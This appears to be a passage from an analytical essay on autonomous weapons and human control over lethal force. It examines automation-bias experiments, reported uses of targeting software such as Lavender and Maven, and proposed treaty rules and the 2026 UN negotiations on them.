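The Ipsos and YouGov surveys are also getting old. Their interviews ended more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made attack drones a familiar sight in the news. Seeing them so often could have made people more opposed to autonomous weapons or more used to the idea.

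### Polls as evidence of a legal standard

Nobody could survey public opinion in 1899, and states have never agreed on how to identify the dictates of public conscience. If polls alone determined them, the law would need a threshold. It is unclear why 61 per cent opposition should be enough to ban a weapon, or whether the weapon would become lawful again if support rose after a terrorist attack. Majorities have sometimes endorsed torturing suspects, and no court would accept such a poll as a defence.

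One could reply that public conscience can only add to the law's protections. This would deal with the torture case but would not distinguish a settled moral conviction from a first reaction to an unfamiliar machine. "Conscience" suggests a judgement that people would stand by after learning the facts and hearing the other side. A survey could get closer to such a judgement by telling respondents that a machine and a soldier would hit the same lawful target with the same risk of error, letting them discuss it, and then asking whether it still matters who decides. If large majorities in many countries said it did, supporters of an independent requirement would have much stronger evidence than the Ipsos figures.

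Some people treat governments' votes as better evidence than public opinion, because states make international law. In December 2023, 152 states, including the United States, voted for General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, with 4 against and 11 abstaining. But a vote for the resolution does not necessarily show support for a separate rule on human control. UN News, quoted by Common Dreams, describes the resolution as confirming that the weapons must respect the laws of war, which even the firmest opponents of such a rule accept.

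## Whether human approval keeps the decision in human hands

People demand human control on grounds of morality, law or public conscience, and most of them assume that a person who must approve a strike really decides on it. Soldiers and diplomats call this arrangement a "human in the loop", and armies say it is how they use software that recommends targets. But if an officer only confirms what a computer proposes, the person killed still has a complaint, because nobody considered him.

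Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers have looked for both in simulated attacks.

### Experiments with simulated strikes

The most alarming results come from two simulations of drone warfare in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave advice, they kept or changed their answer, then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could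 kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and its advice was random.

When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and in 67 per cent in the second, which had 423 people online. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, which is worse than chance. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became more confident in it, although the agreement was no evidence that they were right.

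The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. Participants also had little besides the robot's recommendation to rely on, because the symbol had vanished and they were unsure what they had seen. They did not know that the robot was guessing, so it was fairly reasonable to defer to a partner that seemed competent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who cannot check a recommendation, but weaker evidence about people who can.

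In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short film clips, as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun, and asked them whether to shoot a stranger approaching their colleagues. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. The cadets knew the labels might be wrong and could see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera. With so few participants, the researchers could also have missed a small effect.

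Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

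*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, the researchers estimate that wrong advice from the algorithm led cadets to switch to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

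The cadets were better at recognising aircraft to begin with. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but they do not claim to have proved that military training made the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust of the algorithm, because it seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so 45 per cent would otherwise mean that people almost never took correct advice.

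The most realistic experiment used a replica of a targeting program that an army uses. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the program, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying on a single study.

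An officer who distrusts a machine may still miss its mistakes. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are civilians. A wary officer who rejects 30 per cent of the proposals without being able to tell which are wrong will approve 700, of whom about 70 are civilians, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. Another officer rejects 80 of the 100 civilians and only 90 of the 900 fighters. She approves 830 targets, 20 of them civilians, which lowers the error rate to about 2.4 per cent. The Israeli experiment mainly measured how willing people were to approve targets, so it cannot show which officer its participants resembled.

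The experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Australian and American cadets could compare the advice with what they saw, while the people in the drone simulation could compare it only with a fading memory of what they had seen. An intelligence officer who receives a name and a score from a computer is more like the people in the drone simulation, because nobody can tell from a man's face whether he belongs to an armed group.

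### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of such approvals in a real war is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine with the Israeli outlet Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. The officers said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak.

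According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas, and then let staff use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, confirming that the target was a man, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

That check could catch only one kind of mistake. A man who had taken over a militant's old phone would pass it, and so would a policeman whose pattern of calls looked suspicious. If a tenth of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people in error, though the army did not necessarily attack them all. The officer also said that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores. The error rate was probably higher among them, so the 90 per cent figure meant to justify the attacks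 may not have applied to them.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the army describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and says analysts must independently verify each target.

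A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three confirmed that Lavender scored people by their likelihood of being militants, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. But the Post also reported that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

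Citing the Post, Kahn and colleagues judge that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The Post's range of times does suggest that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but it does not justify the approvals in which nobody checked anything except the target's sex. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test these claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

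If commanders did accept a certain error rate and tell their staff to act on it, people still decided to kill. But they decided about a category, everyone above a certain score, much as a commander does when she launches a munition to search for armoured vehicles. The officer who approved each name was another human step in the process, but did not make a decision about the individual.

### Maven in the war on Iran

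The United States used AI on a larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends targets and weapons to commanders. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries' forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as intended, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

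A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Analysts had put many of them on lists long before the war. Even for new targets, 21 people working around the clock could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets. How carefully people review a target before approving it depends on how many people an army assigns to the work, and a main attraction of the software is that it needs fewer people.

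Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, said in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If the planners worked ordinary weeks for Iraq and twelve-hour days for Iran, the time per target fell from at least 50 hours to about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his product, and much of the time saved may have been clerical, but five minutes is still very little time to find out whether a building's use has changed.

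On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Sources told CNN that the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. More than 120 members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. In late March, they were still waiting for an official explanation.

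Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials blame people for the mistake. The analysts who maintained the target list had overlooked the school or failed to record it, although it had its own website. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the day or two before the strike, but with outdated information they had little reason to doubt the target. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the new wall and entrance.

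If the officials are right, Minab is a stronger argument against trusting human approval than against AI. It does not support autonomous weapons either, since a machine working from the same list would have hit the same school. The early years of Maven also do not show that adding software to human approval protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced Maven there, with no evidence that the program had reduced it. The rise may have had other causes.

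### Drones in Ukraine and air-defence crews

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator during the final approach, so manufacturers have added software that keeps the drone on a target after the operator picks it. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, "Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare", Kateryna Bondar estimated that this raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Finding targets is harder for the software. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of them because the rest are camouflaged.

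Nobody can call off the drone's attack once the link is lost, but the operator has already chosen the particular vehicle it will hit. An officer working through Lavender's list could in principle have refused every strike, but by his own account he considered almost nothing about the people on it. A rule that people must be able to intervene until impact would forbid the drone and allow the list, even though the drone's operator made much more of a decision.

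Air defence has a longer record. When the American Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in March 2003, the computer had misclassified the jet, but soldiers launched the missile. British investigators found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later another Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

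More human involvement can also make things worse. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted their computer when they should have doubted it, so telling all operators to be more sceptical, or less, would not have prevented both kinds of disaster.

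### Why approval can become empty

The Israeli personnel in the experiment distrusted the program, yet Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets with almost no checking. These findings are compatible because participants in an experiment are free to refuse, whereas the officers in Gaza described pressure from above for more targets and an instruction to treat Lavender's output as if it were an order. Kahn and colleagues point out more generally that an army's procedures can lead to bad approvals even if none of its soldiers is biased towards machines.

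Overruling the software can also be risky for a commander. One who does so and turns out to be wrong may look negligent, while one who follows it can say that he used the most advanced tool available, according to an article from the Modern War Institute. This incentive always favors following the software, so it may matter more than any psychological tendency.

Less time makes checking worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI, people under time pressure leaned more heavily on the AI's answers and its errors did more damage, although automation bias did not become more frequent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a program that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer may therefore barely check a recommendation after seeing 99 good ones.

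An officer may also lack the information to refuse sensibly. The Post reported that senior Israeli commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a deeper problem is that a system that sorts and filters information may never show a commander the alternatives, and then she cannot notice that there was a choice. In ordinary automation bias, she sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

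A large number of targets can undermine human judgement even when every approval is careful and every target lawful. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system generated 100 a day. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and in the past armies left many alone because they lacked the capacity to find or strike them. Shereshevsky fears that AI removes this limit and brings armies closer to doing everything the law allows. An officer may have good reasons to approve each of 100 strikes without asking whether there should be 100. This makes it easy to overlook Heyns's second test, whether a lawful killing is also warranted.

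### What might help

No experiment has yet shown a reliable way to keep human approval of lethal force meaningful in combat. Explanations are the most promising feature tested on soldiers so far. In the Israeli experiment, explanations made participants more willing to accept the program's recommendations and, the researchers believe, more thoughtful in evaluating them. But greater acceptance is useful only if the recommendations are good, and a convincing explanation for a wrong target could do harm.

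Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves before they see the machine's advice, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own results give reason for caution, because participants in the drone simulation had already committed to an answer when the robot spoke, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. Thinking first may help only when people have other information to consider, such as a second source of intelligence.

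*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that attackers must verify targets at every stage, and that some precautions can work without the operator. At Minab, an up-to-date database would have helped more than another approval. An army could also test whether its reviewers notice mistakes by adding known false targets to their work, as airports test luggage screeners with images of weapons. If reviewers approved most of the false targets, the army would know that their approval was a weak safeguard.

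### The consequences for each side

A rule that requires only a human in the loop cannot achieve what supporters of human control want. Lavender, as its users described it, would comply with such a rule because an officer approved each target. Anyone who agrees with Asaro that every killing needs an informed and considered judgement has to object to those approvals as strongly as to an autonomous weapon. Those who derive the requirement for human control from IHL have to object just as strongly, since listening for a man's voice falls well short of the verification that Article 57 requires.

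In some operations, people no longer weigh each life before approving a strike. This also weakens the comparison supporters make with machines, because they often speak as if autonomous weapons would replace someone who does. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A fair test would compare autonomous weapons with approvals as armies actually carry them out, including the haste, grief and outdated files.

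Weak human review is also a problem for governments that consider existing law sufficient, because they rely on commanders to apply that law. The American delegation has said that a responsible chain of command assesses each attack, but that assessment offers less protection if the people making it cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. Removing a useless human check would not correct the software's errors, though. If one in ten of the names Lavender produced was wrong, the same names would have been wrong without an officer reviewing them.

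A supporter of human control can still reply that soldiers have a duty even when they neglect it, and that an army unable to consider 400 targets a day properly could attack fewer. This is a good answer for planned strikes on people and buildings, where an attacker that waits usually loses some advantage but does not risk its survival. It does not work for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile, who have to make their judgement before they switch the gun to automatic.

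## How the principle could be written as a rule

Anyone who wants to turn "machines must not decide life and death" into law has to settle which decision a person must make, about whom, and how late. The proposals so far draw on five rules:

- An approval rule: a person must approve each engagement.
- An abort rule: a person must be able to stop the attack at any time.
- A limits rule: users must restrict the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements.
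- An anti-personnel ban: no autonomous weapon may target people.
- A predictability rule: nobody may use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate.

Most governments that want a treaty would combine such rules in what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The approach is popular partly because it leaves so much open. In the 2024 United Nations compilation, Bulgaria would prohibit weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", which few armies would want. China would sort the weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and ban the unacceptable ones, as the CCW did with blinding lasers. Austria would prohibit weapons that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", but a state could still argue that some attacks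 on people do not. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that states still disagree about which weapons and uses to prohibit and which to restrict.

### The draft Protocol VI

The CCW has five protocols, so a new one would be Protocol VI. In 2021 an informal group of ten states, including Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Peru, wanted it to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) that followed was milder and contains no ban on targeting people. Its sponsors were Argentina and ten other states, including Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Peru, Colombia and Palestine joined them for the revised version, which they submitted in 2023 as CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.6. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists all fourteen sponsors.

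The 2022 draft depends on its definition of meaningful human control, which is the threshold of "human judgment and intervention" necessary to maintain human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability. An officer could not tell from this how much judgement is necessary. The rest of the definition is more concrete. It requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon, interact with it, and "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. Nothing in the definition clearly requires a person to approve each target.

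The main prohibition also has a drafting problem. It applies to an autonomous weapon that is designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. If both conditions have to hold, a weapon without meaningful human control would not be prohibited as long as its use complied with IHL principles and the dictates of public conscience. The sponsors may have meant the conditions as two separate grounds for prohibition. In their 2024 joint reply, they describe the revised draft as prohibiting weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and they mention no second condition.

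According to the same reply, the revision added a separate part on regulation, partly taken from a rival proposal by the United States and five allies. People would have to be able to limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. States would also have to test the weapons rigorously and limit the complexity of their data processing, so that users could understand and predict what the weapons do. The rival draft articles, in CCW (2023), present their measures as ways for states to "effectively satisfy" IHL, whereas the sponsors of Protocol VI wanted new law.

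Even so, the sponsors did not propose a rule that would put the principle into effect. Judging by the 2022 text and their summary of the revision, the commander in the desert could still release her munition if she understood, limited and supervised it, and could switch it off.

### The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended new binding rules, including a prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain (ICRC, 2022). Its March 2024 *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* offered model treaty clauses. Under the clause on unpredictable weapons, users must be able to explain what will trigger the weapon and to predict and limit its effects. A munition that had hit only tanks in a thousand trials might meet the requirement to predict effects, but it would still be illegal under this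 clause if nobody could explain how its software recognised them.

The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS is narrower. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited "as required by IHL". With that qualifier, the rule would require nothing more of a state that already obeys IHL.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed two additions to the GGE's draft report. The first would prohibit developing and using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The proposed prohibition covers less conduct than the ICRC's 2024 version, which also prohibited producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapons.

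The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers. It may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank is unlikely to become a civilian object.

Stop Killer Robots supports the anti-personnel ban. Human Rights Watch, one of the coalition's founding members, adds a ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and duties to maintain such control over the rest in its March 2023 *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*. The coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that the Geneva talks may neglect the broader importance of human control as they concentrate on legal compliance. The coalition therefore wants a requirement for human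 control that is independent of legal compliance, although the phrase "meaningful human control" does not guarantee one.

The coalition has also looked for a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, if a majority, currently 65 parties, agrees to a proposal for a protocol, the United Nations must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The November 2026 review conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, but supporters could still try this route.

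### The five rules applied

The table applies the rules to the ship's missile defence, the drone whose operator picks a vehicle, and the two versions of the loitering munition. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude the drone, but the table shows the results as if every rule covered it.

| Rule | Ship's missile defence | Drone with a chosen target | Munition searching for armoured vehicles | Munition searching for armed people | What the rule carries out |
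|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Forbidden in automatic mode | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | The life-and-death principle |
| Abort | Allowed if the crew can switch it off in time | Forbidden if jamming can cut the link | Allowed only with a reliable link | Allowed only with a reliable link | Mainly IHL |
| Limits | Allowed in a set sector | Allowed | Allowed in a small area for a short time | Allowed in an empty desert, unless targets must be military objects | IHL, with some extra caution |
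| Anti-personnel ban | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Part of the principle, and IHL |
| Predictability | Allowed if well tested | Allowed | Allowed where the commander knows what traffic to expect | Allowed in an empty desert, probably forbidden among civilians | IHL |

Only the approval rule carries out the principle, and its effect depends on what counts as approval. In *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, Welsh (2019) drafted two versions of a Protocol VI. One requires a human between the selection of a target and the attack on it. The other accepts a human in the "wider loop", which includes defining the classes of target. The second version could permit both munitions, since a person always writes the target profile. For a similar reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find a Dutch approach deeply problematic, especially where civilians are present, to the extent that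 it leaves a weapon unrestrained after deployment.

The stricter version goes too far in forbidding a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile. Drafters could avoid this by requiring approval only for attacks expected to kill someone. They would also have to require that the approver has seen the evidence and has the time and authority to refuse. Otherwise, an officer could comply by spending 20 seconds on each name. Finally, they would have to decide whether a commander who has seen four tanks may approve attacking all four at once.

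A rule of this kind would not restrict artillery. That is awkward as moral philosophy but normal in law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, bans blinding lasers even though international humanitarian law lets soldiers shoot to kill.

The abort rule lets people veto an attack but doesn't require them to decide to make it. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the target dies. The rule fits the duty to cancel unlawful attacks much better than it fits the principle.

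Limits can come close to approval if they are tight enough. Suppose the commander is watching one tank and confines the munition to targets within 100 metres of it, for one minute and one engagement. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time, so if no other armoured vehicle is within 600 metres of the tank, the munition can hit only the tank she has seen. With a larger circle and a two-hour limit, the same rule lets it hit vehicles she doesn't know about. None of these proposals sets a maximum area or duration, and no single figure would suit both the open sea and a town.

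### People inside vehicles

The anti-personnel ban would not protect a tank's crew. The ICRC reasonably defends this distinction on the legal ground that a person's status can change much faster than a tank's. The argument is incomplete, because a crew can also surrender, and a munition that recognises only the vehicle may not detect the surrender.

The ICRC's ethical argument is harder to confine to people on foot. Its submission says that killing people through a machine process undermines the attacker's agency and the victim's dignity. If so, the same is true when the victims are in a tank. A supporter of the limit could reply that the weapon's sensors describe the vehicle, so the weapon does not reduce the crew to data. That answers Costa Rica's complaint about data points, but the crew would still be killed without any person having considered them.

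A more convincing defence is that weapons treaties often protect people incompletely. The 1997 mine treaty banned only anti-personnel mines because those were the ones states were willing to give up. Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, although they kill the people in the vehicles. The proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is a similar compromise, which removes the weapons whose targets are hardest to judge in advance but only partly fulfils the principle.

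By itself, the ban would also be easy to evade. An army could program a munition to search for motorcycles or mobile phones and claim that it was attacking objects. The ICRC's reference to a profile that "otherwise represents" people might cover the phones. The ICRC's second rule would cover both, since neither is military by nature. But many armed groups fight from pickup trucks. Under that rule, an army could use autonomous weapons against another army's tanks but perhaps not against a militia's trucks, however well armed they were.

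### Weapons that software can convert

A drone that can follow a vehicle its operator has chosen already has most of the equipment it needs to find one without the operator. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other scholars, warns in a working paper that making such a weapon fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch" (ICRAC, 2018). An army could therefore own thousands of legal drones and make them fully autonomous in the first week of a war.

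According to the same paper, a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could see that most of them had no room for a crew. But it would also ban the remotely piloted drones on which Ukraine and Russia now depend, and many attacks in which a person chooses the target.

The ICRC would apply its limits according to how an army uses a weapon. Its submission suggests that they need not apply while a person operates a weapon with its autonomous mode turned off. The bans have no such exception, so a drone with a built-in mode for hunting people would presumably be illegal even with that mode off. A drone without that mode would remain legal, even if the mode could be added later.

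### Checking compliance

Arms inspectors usually rely on something they can count or measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts this example and points out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI.

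An article in Lawfare proposes checking after an attack whether a human controlled it, because inspecting a weapon's software would not be enough. It argues that armed forces would find such inspections far too intrusive, and that a state could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

The physicist Mark Gubrud and his colleague Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to do this in 2013. The weapon would record what the operator saw and did, and the state would deposit a short digital fingerprint of each record while keeping the record secret. If an international body later questioned an attack, the state would have to produce the matching record. Any change to the file would change its fingerprint, so the state could not rewrite the record afterwards. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) offered their framework as an answer to the objection that states will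 never open their software to inspectors.

The method would make cheating harder but not impossible. A state could fake a record before depositing its fingerprint, or deny that the attack was its own. Investigators might then need physical evidence, and *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes using the methods forensic analysts already use to examine drones. Even an honest record cannot fully show that the principle was followed, because it can prove that an officer pressed a button and how long she took, but not that she thought about the person she was about to kill.

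Some limits are easier to check because they depend on hardware. If a munition's battery lasts 20 minutes, no software update can keep the munition flying for two hours. An inspector could measure the battery's capacity without learning anything about the target profile.

The draft Protocol VI relies on much weaker methods. Its 2022 version requires national laws against violations, consultations between the parties and annual reports on compliance, but no inspections. The ICRC thinks disagreement over verification should not hold up a ban, since the CCW's protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention also lack verification provisions. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, so an unverified treaty would not be unusual.

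Such a rule could still fail. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An unverified ban on autonomous weapons would probably restrain armies that take legal advice seriously more than those that do not. That is a reason to work on verification, though a clearer law would also reduce unlawful killings by armies that try to obey it.

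### Defending against swarms

Suppose 60 attack drones fly towards a base at 50 metres per second, and its radar detects them 5 kilometres away, giving the defenders 100 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve only 20, so a strict approval rule would let most of the swarm through unless the base had more operators. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue against applying one standard to every weapon, because milder control may be enough for defences against incoming rockets and missiles. The same reasoning applies to uncrewed drones. The other four rules would let the base defend itself automatically, provided the crew had set the sector and could switch the guns off.

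Speed also creates dangers beyond a single battle. In its summary of a 2024 conference in Vienna, reproduced in the United Nations compilation, Austria warns that weapons valued for their speed may leave no room for meaningful human control and may destabilise international security. Two automatic systems could react to each other's movements before either government understood what was happening. This risk is a stronger reason to restrict automatic attacks on another country's launchers than to restrict a gun that only shoots down incoming weapons.

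The approval rule would be the greatest handicap in a different battle, where an outnumbered army faces tanks under heavy jamming. The jamming would cut its munitions off from the operators who have to approve each strike, and exempting targets with nobody on board would not help, because the tanks have crews. Operators could approve an attack on a column they had already seen, but they could not launch munitions to find and hit the next one. A government that accepts the principle has to accept that handicap or allow an exception for defenders, which an attacker would also claim.

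The anti-personnel ban would require much less. Soldiers crossing 600 metres of open ground at 3 metres per second take 200 seconds, twice as long as the drones take, and an operator can approve fire at a whole assault line at once. Jamming does not affect a gun connected to its operator by cable. Armies would give up some future weapons, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

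## What states agreed in 2026 and what they took out

None of the five rules became law in 2026. In September the GGE adopted a non-binding report whose clauses on human control were weaker than most of the proposals. In November the parties to the CCW gave the group two more years to work on the clauses. The clauses had changed several times in the months before the September report, and their supporters lost something at almost every stage.

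### The rolling text of December 2025

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS dealt with human control in two paragraphs of its third section. Under paragraph 6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within "international law, in particular IHL". Paragraph 7 listed measures by which states "should" ensure this:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives "due regard for ethical considerations".
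- Its users can anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects".

Ethics had a modest place in this list. A commander could give it due regard by thinking about it, and then ignore it. But no other phrase in the two paragraphs referred to anything beyond the law, so this was the only one on which a government could have based a moral objection to lawful killing by machine.

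The last measure would have done more for the life-and-death principle. A soldier is not an object, so a state that followed this measure would not have sent an autonomous weapon to find and kill the soldier in the desert. The ICRC reads the measure more strictly, as limiting the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Even so, it would not have protected the people inside those objects, and no measure in the list required a person to approve each death.

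### The drafts of June and July

At the March session, the United States did not persuade the group to replace "human control" with its own phrase about good faith and care. The chair issued a new rolling text on 5 June and turned it into a draft report on 7 July, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list of documents.

The July draft was stronger than the December text in one respect. According to the ICRC, it added a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if people can say why it did it. The draft also kept the December text's prohibition on using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires.

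But the draft no longer included the limit to military objects. In August the ICRC asked states to restore it and to add a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, while urging them to protect everything else in the draft as a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. The measure closest to the life-and-death principle was gone weeks before the final session, where most of the bargaining concerned other clauses.

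### What changed in the last week

The GGE met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September. The table compares the December wording with the outcome, as the chair and delegations described it a week later.

| Subject | December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |
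| Law to comply with | "international law, in particular IHL" | "international law applicable in armed conflict" |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No separate prohibition |
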